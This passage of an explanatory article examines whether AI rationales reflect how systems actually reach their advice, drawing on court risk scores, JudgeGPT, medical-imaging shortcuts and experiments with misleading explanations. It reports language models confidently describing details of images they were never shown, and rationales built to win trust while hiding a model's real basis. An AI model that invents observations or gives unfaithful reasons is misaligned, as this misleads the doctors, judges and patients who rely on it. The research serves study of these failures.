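The researchers then subtracted the estimated effect of age and tried to predict the rest of each score from the defendant's criminal history, but the predictions were poor. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends heavily on age and apparently only weakly on criminal history. They also found people with long records and low scores, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had the lowest possible score for risk of violence. Data entry errors could explain such cases, but outsiders can't check because the full calculation is secret.

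The developer's employees Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied that the formula was "a clearly informal description" for practitioners, and that the guide was not the place to discuss how the model transforms its variables. Rudin, Wang and Coker quote this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) and take it as a sign that their curve was right. Jackson and Mendoza also wrote that every agency using the tool has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and colleagues respond that the person who receives the score does not have this access. Because of *State v. Loomis*, sentencing courts in Wisconsin also get a written warning that the developer has withheld how the tool weighs its factors.

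The two sides also disagreed about the number of inputs. Critics often say that COMPAS uses 137. In 2018, equivant said in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different study, that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent score uses at most 26 questionnaire items. The figures of six and 26 may be compatible, because a subscale that combines several answers could count as one input.

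The evidence for the age curve is fairly strong, since the curve appears directly in the data and fits the developer's reply. The finding on criminal history is less secure because the researchers had none of the answers on vocation and education or on substance abuse. They had also counted charges, while the developer said COMPAS counts arrests. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, they began to see a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history.

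Age, unlike the scanner's text mark in the hospital example, has a real connection to the outcome. Younger people tend to reoffend more, and simple public models also use age to predict reoffending. The danger is that a judge will misunderstand what the score is based on. Suppose a 19-year-old with a short record scores 8. A judge who assumes the 8 reflects violence may impose a harsher sentence, when the score may mostly reflect youth, which some judges would regard as a reason for leniency. A judge who considers youth a risk might count it twice, once through the score and again in their own assessment. Rudin and colleagues argue that judges who don't know how much each factor contributes to a score can't sensibly adjust it for something it leaves out, such as progress in a new drug treatment programme.

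Other instruments avoid this problem. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts use before trial, gives whole-number weights to nine factors, so a judge who sees the points also sees the basis of the score. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on AI and judges and report that most instruments in use rely on older statistical methods of this general kind. They found only one real-world use of more advanced machine learning to assess the risk of crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

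### How far risk scores change rulings

It is hard to say whether a risk score was right in a particular case. If the score gives a defendant a 30% chance of reoffending, it is consistent with the defendant reoffending or not. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns what would have happened on release.

Researchers assess risk instruments over many cases. A common measure is the probability that an instrument gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had the bad outcome than to one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite results between 0.64 and 0.73 for six instruments used before trial. The risk scores are therefore informative but often rank people wrongly, so even a judge who perfectly understood the basis for them would sometimes have good reason to depart from them.

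The first randomised field trial of a risk score, by Imai and colleagues, tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the trial covered 1,891 cases and that rulings followed the PSA's recommendation 70% of the time when the score was available. The score did not significantly change how often rulings were wrong about who would reoffend, whether too strict or too lenient.

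The 70% figure doesn't measure influence, because a judge may agree with a recommendation without needing it. If *a* is the share of cases in which the judge would have agreed anyway, and *r* is the share of the remaining cases in which the recommendation changes the judge's mind, then:

agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

A 70% agreement rate doesn't show how often the score changed a judge's ruling. A judge who would have agreed with the score in 60% of cases anyway changed the ruling in a quarter of the rest, while one who would have agreed in 70% anyway changed none. The unchanged error rates don't show how often rulings changed either, since a score could improve many rulings and worsen about as many.

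Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the trial also had only one judge, and argue that its design could have made this judge less responsive to the score. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike, but sees scores in only half the cases, may decide to ignore them in every case. In one of their models, a judge starts to follow recommendations only after scores have appeared in more than a certain share of past cases. If that share is 60%, the judge would ignore the PSA in a trial that shows it in half the cases, but follow it if the court adopted it for every case. Raji and Liu show that such behaviour would distort the trial's result, but they don't show that the judge in Wisconsin behaved this way.

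Non-randomised studies suggest somewhat larger effects but are less reliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which covered 22 studies and found that risk assessment was associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (0.85). They call these reductions small, although an odds ratio of 0.63 would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. The better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

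Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They found no sign that judges follow the scores blindly. In Virginia, one instrument's sentencing recommendations had less influence over time. Most of this evidence comes from a few tools in the United States, and their review was not based on an exhaustive search.

Judges resisted risk scores, whereas doctors and students in the medical experiments often followed wrong advice. But a risk score comes without the supporting reasons that a language model can write, so judges' resistance to scores doesn't show that they would also resist a well-written legal argument.

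### The reasons behind an override

Judges can also have poor reasons for departing from a score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. To find out why, the researchers collected details that the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness and whether the defendant lived in another state. They took these details from case reports and used them to predict the judges' rulings.

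According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges who outperformed the algorithm were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct before trial particularly well. A colleague might well find that reason convincing, because someone who lives out of state can seem less likely to return to court. The result is only suggestive because there were so few judges.

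The reasons judges give can also differ from what their rulings depend on. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a bail experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule with only two factors best fit the decisions of 75.5% of participants. A study of US trademark cases found that courts claim to weigh up to 13 factors when judging whether consumers would confuse two brands, but that two seem to decide the outcome.

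These studies infer what judges relied on from patterns in their rulings, so redundant factors can distort the results, as redundant findings can in tests of language models. Still, an AI's rationale should be compared with the reasons human judges actually give, which may also be incomplete or unfaithful.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

A risk score gives a judge a number, while a language model can write the text of a ruling. The largest trial of such a tool in court took place in Pakistan, where Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT. It looks up Pakistani statutes and rulings and writes its answers from them.

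The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts to three groups. The first got JudgeGPT and training on how to use it for judicial work. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. Before the experiment, about a quarter of the judges were familiar with large language models. Training on JudgeGPT raised usage to about four times the level in the second group.

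Court records list resolved cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts with higher and lower exposure to judges from the first group. A district with median exposure resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than it would have without exposure, an increase of 6.3% over the average. At the 25th percentile of exposure, the estimate was 616 more cases a year. Appeals did not rise with exposure and, if anything, fell slightly.

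Mehmood and colleagues also compared opinions written before and after the trial began. Once the trial was under way, judges with access to JudgeGPT wrote opinions with more text classified as AI-generated. The researchers found little evidence that quality suffered, as measured by readability, length and ratings from a language model that experts had validated. The ratings improved slightly. They also found no systematic changes in religious or gender bias in the opinions' language.

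This is good evidence that an AI assistant with suitable training can help courts resolve more cases without an obvious loss of quality. It doesn't show whether the reasons given in the opinions were the actual reasons for the rulings.

### Why appeals and text quality can't answer it

Two judges hear identical land disputes. The first believes the plaintiff's witness, decides for the plaintiff and then asks an AI assistant to draft the reasons. The draft relies on a valid point about the property deed that the judge had not considered, and the judge signs it. The second judge is undecided and asks the assistant about the law. The answer includes the same point about the deed, which persuades the judge to rule for the plaintiff.

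Both courts issue the same ruling with the same text, so a reader would rate the two opinions equally and the losing party would have the same grounds for an appeal. But the point about the deed decided only the second case. In the first, the written reasons are not the ones the judge relied on, and they may not reflect anything the assistant's answer depended on either.

Appeal rates are a rough measure even of whether rulings are correct. Losing parties weigh the cost of an appeal against their chance of winning, and a fluent opinion could discourage them by making a weak ruling look solid. Fewer appeals might therefore mean better rulings, more persuasive writing or both. Ratings of text quality, even if perfectly accurate, would assess only the written argument and not its role in the decision.

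JudgeGPT's chat logs are better evidence of the judges' reasoning because they record what judges asked for. Judges mainly used the assistant to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. Judges trained on the tool shifted towards improving and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions, where errors are harder to check. If a judge submits a finished draft for polishing, the reasons in it are more likely to be the judge's own because they existed before the AI's text. But the logs can't show what a judge had decided before opening the assistant.

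Court policy can have the same problem. Williams reports that a New York advisory committee says judges may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. The first judge in the example complied in one sense, because the judge made the decision before any drafting. But judges often discover while writing that an argument doesn't work, and a judge who delegates the drafting may lose that check on the decision.

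### The experiment that is missing for judges

None of these studies gave sitting judges correct advice with reasons known to be unfaithful. The PSA is poorly suited to such a test because its points are the actual calculation behind its score. COMPAS would suit it better, but researchers outside the company that makes it can't tell how closely any account of its factors matches the real formula. In Pakistan, the researchers varied access and training but did not vary the faithfulness of JudgeGPT's reasons.

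In the closest experiment, *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani gave people with relevant expertise misleading explanations of a bail model and found that these could increase trust in it. This supports the worry that a plausible explanation can hide an unacceptable basis for a model's output. But the study measured trust in the model and did not observe judges ruling on real defendants.

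Results from doctors may not carry over to judges either, because a court has checks that a clinic lacks. Lawyers for each side have a motive to attack bad reasoning, and they may soon point out if a judge repeats a false statement about the facts or the law. They are less able to catch reasons that are true but unfaithful, meaning that the reasons don't reflect how the AI reached its advice.

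## What happens when the hidden cue stops pointing to the right answer?

The system starts to give wrong advice and makes the same kind of mistake in every case where the cue has failed. Suppose the hospital in the first example buys new portable scanners that print no text in the corner of the image. Without that text, the pneumonia tool starts to miss pneumonia in patients too ill to leave the ward. If the old scanners go to a clinic for healthy visitors, the tool starts to report pneumonia in people who don't have it.

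When new cases differ from the training data in a way that breaks the patterns a system learned, researchers call the change a distribution shift. Medical researchers have often created these shifts on purpose, by moving a tool to another hospital or altering its input. Claims about their effects in courts rest more on argument than on experiments.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

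The network that could tell which department had taken an X-ray was one part of *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai images showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled these images also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

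The researchers trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. On new images from the same two places, it had an AUC (the measure described earlier for risk scores, based on ranking pairs of cases) of 0.931. On the Indiana images, its AUC was 0.815.

The network could have achieved much of its 0.931 AUC without reading the lungs. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone had an AUC of 0.861 on the same test. Most patients with pneumonia were at Mount Sinai and most without it were at the NIH, so knowing the hospital was enough to correctly rank roughly three-quarters of the pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. When the researchers tested the network on each hospital separately, which made this cue useless, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

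Every test image was new to the network, so it had not simply memorised its training data. Developers normally check for memorisation by testing on cases held back from training. That check can't expose reliance on the hospital, because the held-back cases come from the same hospitals as the training cases.

Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the cue. They put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the two hospitals changed.

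| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A buyer who relied on the middle column would choose the network in the top row, which scored lowest in Indiana. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the differences within the last column are imprecise. The gap between the two columns is better established, since it was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets and close to zero in the balanced one.

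Removing one obvious mark would not have solved the problem. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

The COVID-19 detectors that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined had an even stronger cue. Early in the pandemic, developers often took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another, so a network could get every answer right by recognising the collection. A 2021 article from the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, reports that accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals. The researchers also trained networks on a collection from a single region, which they expected to contain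 fewer misleading cues, and found a similar fall. The team built and audited hundreds of networks, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, so the problem was not limited to one network.

Heat maps highlighted the markers that label left and right, the corners of the image and the patient's diaphragm. But Janizek told the Allen School that such a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many images. A clinician who sees one patient at a time might therefore miss them. DeGrave thought that clinical use of these detectors was rare or nonexistent, so the study found a fault during testing and did not document harm to patients.

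### Ink beside a mole

Hospitals differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to blame a fall in accuracy on one cue. A study of skin lesions isolated a single one. Doctors often mark a suspicious lesion with a violet surgical pen, so a network trained on their photographs could learn to associate the ink with melanoma. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network that had approval as a medical device in Europe and had learned from more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed 130 lesions with and without ink, then cropped the ink out of the marked images. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

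| Image | Melanomas flagged, out of 23 | Harmless moles wrongly flagged, out of 107 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No ink | 22 | 17 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 |

The lesions were the same each time, so the ink very probably caused the 41 extra false alarms. Heat maps also linked the ink to these errors, so in this case an explanation helped expose the shortcut. Cropping the images reduced false alarms to well below the level for unmarked skin, which suggests that other things around the lesion had also been misleading the network.

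In a clinic where doctors used ink to mark only melanomas, the network would have flagged every marked lesion correctly, and its reliance on the ink would have looked like skill. It would have started making errors when someone marked a harmless mole.

### Cues that depend on how people are treated

Testing at another hospital doesn't expose every bad cue. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. Such a network could do well at any hospital that treats the condition the same way. In an emergency department, it could miss patients with a collapsed lung because nobody has inserted a tube yet.

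In a well-known case from the mid-1990s, a US project trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one system learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the system to send them home would have taken away the care that made asthma a sign of low risk.

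A model that used this rule would have predicted past deaths more accurately than one that ignored asthma. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home without the intensive care that had kept such patients alive. Following the advice would itself have changed the link between asthma and survival, even if the hospital, patients and equipment had stayed the same.

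Unlike a scanner's text mark, asthma is medically relevant to pneumonia. But the models wrongly treated it as a sign of lower risk, because it served as a stand-in for intensive care, which their patient data did not include.

The researchers spotted the asthma rule because the system that learned it stated its rules in readable form. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The networks had presumably learned the asthma pattern too. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they decided against using the networks on patients because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned to recommend sending them home.

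Their caution seems to have been justified. Caruana and colleagues later used records of 14,199 patients from the project to fit a model that graphs the effect of each factor. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a later talk on this work, states that the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time, because the readable system had not learned them.

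A cue can also stop pointing to the right answer when courts change how they treat defendants. A risk assessment instrument learns from the records of past defendants, and bail reform can change what those records imply about new ones. In *Danger Ahead* (2018), Koepke and Robinson call the results "zombie predictions" because the old data reflect risks that the reform has reduced.

Suppose an instrument adds points for each court date a defendant has missed. Many of these defendants forgot the date or had no way to get to court. The court then starts sending text reminders and paying for transport. A past missed date is now weaker evidence that a defendant will miss the next one, but the instrument still adds the same number of points for it.

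Suppose 30% of defendants with a certain score missed court before the reform, only 18% would now, and a judge detains anyone whose risk is above 25%. If the judge relies on the old figure, the whole group will be detained even though their risk is now below 25%. The court then can't see how many would have shown up if released, so it will collect no evidence that the score is out of date.

A judge can't tell this from the rationale, which is both true and faithful, since the defendant did miss those court dates and they did raise the score. A faithful rationale still helps, because a judge who knows that missed dates raise the score can ask whether the reminders have changed what a missed date indicates. If the rationale listed other factors instead, the judge would have no reason to ask.

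The size of the problem depends on the reform. Some reforms could even make an old score too low. This could happen if a reform releases people whom the old system would have detained, because the records contain no information on how such people behave when free.

### Medical questions without the familiar answer or image

Like a scan with a text mark, a multiple-choice question contains cues that a language model can use as a shortcut. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. A model that works out the answer and finds it missing should pick the new option.

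All six models did worse on these 68 questions than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 right answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54 and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The other three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each got between 18 and 25 fewer questions right.

Bedi and colleagues interpret the falls in accuracy as a sign that the models match familiar patterns. But the new questions may also be harder, because a model has to be confident that every other option is wrong instead of just picking the best one. The researchers did not give the modified questions to doctors, who might also have done worse on them. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, had the smallest falls.

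Questions about medical images allow a more direct test, because researchers can remove the image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) did this with questions from two medical journals. The table shows the results for GPT-5.

| Questions | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| *JAMA* | 86.6% | 82.9% |
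| 175 from the *New England Journal* that clinicians agreed need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |

The first two rows may reflect sound reasoning, since the text often describes the patient in detail. The third row is harder to defend, because the text alone should not have raised scores above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on these questions without images, mostly because it refused to answer, which was the better response.

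The wrong options seem to have been part of the cue. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four with irrelevant options from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20.0%. Its accuracy with the image rose to 90.9%, because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out.

Another of their tests comes closer to a real shift. For 40 questions, they kept the text the same and swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. A model that chose its answer from the text, or from a remembered question, would give the same answer after the swap, when it was no longer correct. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read, which could explain part of the fall.

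*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that somewhat newer models could also answer many questions about images and videos without seeing them. Across six sets of such questions, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and two other models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The researchers also trained a small text-only language model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same set, it outscored the leading commercial models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

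In a clinic, a failed upload could leave a model without an image. When Asadi and colleagues asked models about images they had not supplied, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from these missing images were skewed towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. The researchers conclude that it is impossible to tell from accuracy scores or written reasoning whether a model used the image.

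Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedQA-MM* that these results don't prove that the models ignore images when they have them. (This is not the Wang team that tested answers presented as logical proof.) Across six sets of medical image questions, open models averaged 62.6% with everything supplied, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options.

Wang and colleagues also edited 306 questions in which the right option was conspicuously longer or more specific than the others. After the edits reduced that difference, average accuracy fell by 6.6 points. Some answers followed the cue, with models choosing the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options slightly less often. Outside an exam, a doctor usually has no list of options to offer, so a model that relies on their length or wording would lose that cue.

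### Clinicians who could see the irrelevant cue

A clinician may still notice when a tool's cue has failed, especially if the tool's explanation shows the fault. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2022 and 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Their accuracy on two cases without AI was 73.0%.

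Each clinician was then due to see six cases with AI ratings, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps. The table shows how the clinicians' accuracy changed from 73.0%.

| | Without heat map | With heat map |
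| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models showed the fault. The map for the age-based model, for example, highlighted features such as low bone density, which lie outside the lungs and are not signs of pneumonia. Yet the maps recovered only about two of the 11.3 points lost, and the recovery was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2 points, so the maps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point recovery would leave a substantial loss.

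These heat maps were faithful, so the clinicians had a chance to notice the shortcut. An unfaithful map that coloured a plausible patch of lung would have hidden it. Clinicians would be unlikely to do better with such a map, but the study did not include any, so we can't tell how much worse they would do.

The researchers built the bias into the models on purpose, but such bias could also arise by accident. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior authors, gives the example of records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on those records could learn to rate women as lower risk.

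### How a helpful rationale can become harmful

Because explanations tend to make people follow advice, they can reduce errors while the AI is accurate and increase them after a shift, as a simple model shows. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of wrong advice that users catch and correct, and *w* the share of right advice that they wrongly override. The final error rate is

(1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) + *aw*

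The first term is the wrong advice that users accept, and the second is the right advice that they reject. Suppose that users without a rationale catch 40% of wrong advice and override 4% of right advice, and that a convincing rationale halves both rates, to 20% and 2%. These hypothetical rates give the following results per 1,000 cases.

| AI accuracy | Rationale shown? | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice overridden | Total errors |
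| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | No | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| 95% | Yes | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| 60% | No | 240 | 24 | 264 |
| 60% | Yes | 320 | 12 | 332 |

A hospital that tested the tool while it was 95% accurate would find that the rationale prevented nine errors per 1,000 cases, and would reasonably decide to show it. If a shift then cut the tool's accuracy to 60%, the same rationale would add 68 errors per 1,000 cases.

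The rationale stops helping when the two effects cancel out. If it lowers *c* by Δ*c* and *w* by Δ*w*, this happens at an accuracy of

Δ*c* / (Δ*c* + Δ*w*) = 0.20 / 0.22 ≈ 0.91

This figure depends heavily on the assumed numbers. The same formula gives the break-even points calculated earlier from experiments, about 44% for Khanna and colleagues' medical students and 58% for Xu and colleagues' laypeople. An explanation with those effects would still do slightly more good than harm at 60% accuracy. The break-even point is much higher for the illustrative users because they rarely reject right advice even without a rationale, so adding one can prevent few such rejections.

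Testing with highly accurate advice also reveals little about how well users catch errors, because there are few to catch. At 95% accuracy, the version with a rationale would tie with the version without one even if its users caught only 2% of wrong advice. At 60% accuracy, those users would have to catch 37% to tie.

The model makes several assumptions:

- Users behave the same way after the shift. In reality, they might become suspicious as errors accumulate, or the new errors might be harder to spot than the old ones.
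- Anyone who catches wrong advice goes on to find the right answer. This is more realistic for a yes-or-no question than for a choice among many diseases.
- All errors cost the same, so a missed cancer counts no more than an unnecessary scan.
- The rationale stays equally convincing. This is plausible for an unfaithful one, because a text generator or heat map that never reflected the cue need not change when the cue fails. A faithful rationale would give users a chance to catch more errors, though Jabbour's clinicians made little use of that chance.

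### Why accuracy monitoring misses the problem

While the cue still works, a hospital that compares a tool's recommendations with final diagnoses will see nothing wrong.

Overall accuracy can easily hide a few early failures. Suppose a tool is 97% accurate when its cue works and 57% accurate when it doesn't. If the cue fails for 5% of patients, overall accuracy is 95%. If new equipment makes the cue fail for half of all patients, accuracy falls to 77%. The hospital could have found the problem earlier by measuring accuracy separately for the 5% of patients for whom the cue already failed, but it would have needed to know the cue to identify them. Tests before use can check for suspected cues directly, whereas routine monitoring usually tracks only results.

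The errors also have a common cause. Different doctors often make different mistakes, so a second opinion has a good chance of catching them. If two doctors each miss one error in ten, independently, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if both accept the same convincing but wrong rationale, they could miss the same errors, and the second opinion would add almost nothing. A tool used at many hospitals can also fail at all of them when a manufacturer changes its scanners.

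After the shift, monitoring may be slow to detect the errors because the tool can influence the records used to check it. If a doctor accepts the tool's wrong diagnosis of pneumonia and enters it in the patient's notes, a later audit may count the diagnosis as correct. The error will become apparent only if something else contradicts it, such as a laboratory result or a patient who doesn't recover.

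## Do people learn the wrong reason from correct advice?

They can, but the evidence is weaker than some of the research suggests. In the main experiment, people who had read correct advice with false reasons later explained the subject less well than people who had seen only the advice. But they were not significantly worse at classifying new examples on their own. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with clinicians or judges.

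### How a false reason could stick

*Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a puzzle that asks for the odd word out. An AI correctly picked "flowers" but explained that the other words were all colours, when the real reason was that they were all names of flowers. If the other words were "rose", "violet" and "lilac", which are both flowers and colours, someone who believed the explanation would get this puzzle right and could solve others like it by looking for colours. That method would fail on a list that included "daisy", which is a flower but not a colour.

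Checking the AI's answer would not expose the wrong reason, because the answer is right. It could even strengthen people's belief in that reason, since they may take the correct answer as confirmation of it.

Whether a learner is misled about medicine or law depends on whether the reason is true, not on whether it is faithful. In the hospital example, a trainee who studies the red patch sees a real sign of pneumonia and is wrong only about how the tool works. A faithful heat map could teach a worse lesson if it marked the chest tube that a classifier uses to detect a collapsed lung, because a trainee might start to look for tubes too.

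Medical educators call the broader problem "mis-skilling", which *Educational strategies for clinical supervision of artificial intelligence use* defines as the reinforcement of incorrect behaviour by an AI's errors or bias. Mis-skilling differs from deskilling, which is the loss of a skill someone already had.

### False reasons for architectural styles

Spitzer and colleagues ran the most direct test, an experiment in which the AI's advice was always correct. The 160 participants, recruited online without regard to expertise, classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They first read a correct description of each style and classified six photographs alone. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups for 12 more photographs. One group had no help, one saw only the AI's answer, one saw the answer with a correct explanation, and one saw it with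 an incorrect explanation. Finally, everyone classified six new photographs alone and described each style in their own words.

GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The incorrect ones described a different style from the one the AI had named, but they mentioned things visible in the photograph, so participants would not spot them just by glancing at the building. Participants could reopen the correct descriptions while they had the AI's help.

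The "before" column in the table follows from the gains that the researchers report. Random guessing would score 33.3% on the photographs.

| Group (40 people each) | Accuracy before | Accuracy during the main task | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice alone | 51.6% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
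| Advice, correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice, incorrect explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While the AI was available, people given incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people given correct ones. Because the advice was always right, every error in these groups came from someone not following it. People given incorrect explanations did not differ significantly from people given advice alone.

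The results for the final six photographs do not establish the claim in the paper's abstract that incorrect explanations impaired procedural knowledge, meaning the ability to do the task. None of the planned comparisons between the incorrect-explanation group and each of the other groups showed a significant loss. The closest to significance was a gap of 9.2 points behind the group with correct explanations (*p* = 0.085). But that group was already 6.7 points ahead before anyone saw any advice, presumably by chance, so only about 2.5 points of the gap arose during the experiment. People with incorrect explanations still improved by 11.2 points.

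Spitzer and colleagues also point to the fall in accuracy when the AI's help ended. It was largest in the incorrect-explanation group (22.7 points), but almost as large with advice alone (22.5) and not much smaller with correct explanations (20.0). Someone who had only copied the AI's answers would also become less accurate without them, so the fall is a poor measure of what people had learned or forgotten.

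The written descriptions are better evidence of harm. People who had read incorrect explanations scored 7.8 points lower than those who had seen advice alone, a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.046). They did not score significantly lower than the other two groups. A language model graded the descriptions, and its grades agreed well with those of two human coders.

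A low score could mean that people had adopted the false reasons, or that conflicting information had left them confused. The grades measured how correct and complete each description was, and did not count how often people repeated a feature from a false explanation. The session took only about 15 minutes. Longer exposure could entrench false reasons, as the researchers suggest, or give people more chances to notice that the reasons don't fit.

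### Misleading explanations for logic puzzles

The odd-word puzzle comes from a smaller experiment, in which Cabitza and colleagues gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 students on a master's course in artificial intelligence. The students saw answers and explanations in a simulated version of ChatGPT. Thirteen of the answers were right, but six of those came with misleading explanations that gave an irrelevant reason for the right answer. The researchers put nine of the right answers first to build trust.

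When the AI was right, students were significantly less accurate if its explanation was misleading. The effect was large. A randomly chosen score with correct explanations would be higher than a randomly chosen score with misleading ones about 79% of the time. The effect was greater for weaker students. The correct and misleading explanations accompanied different puzzles, which could have distorted the comparison, but the researchers report that the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier.

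Cabitza and colleagues describe the "XAI (explainable AI) halo effect" in two ways. In the body of the paper, it means a bad explanation makes people wary of correct advice, so they reject it. In the abstract, it means the explanation influences people so much that they don't check whether the advice is correct.

The first description fits the accuracy results better, since anyone who accepted the correct advice would have got the puzzle right. But the students' confidence in their answers was not significantly lower with misleading explanations, so there is little sign of wariness. Some may have believed the false reason, applied it to the answer options themselves and reached a different answer. They would then have learned the wrong reason, but the experiment can't distinguish this from distrust. The students also never solved new puzzles without the AI, so the results do not show whether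 any false reason lasted.

### Errors that outlast the AI

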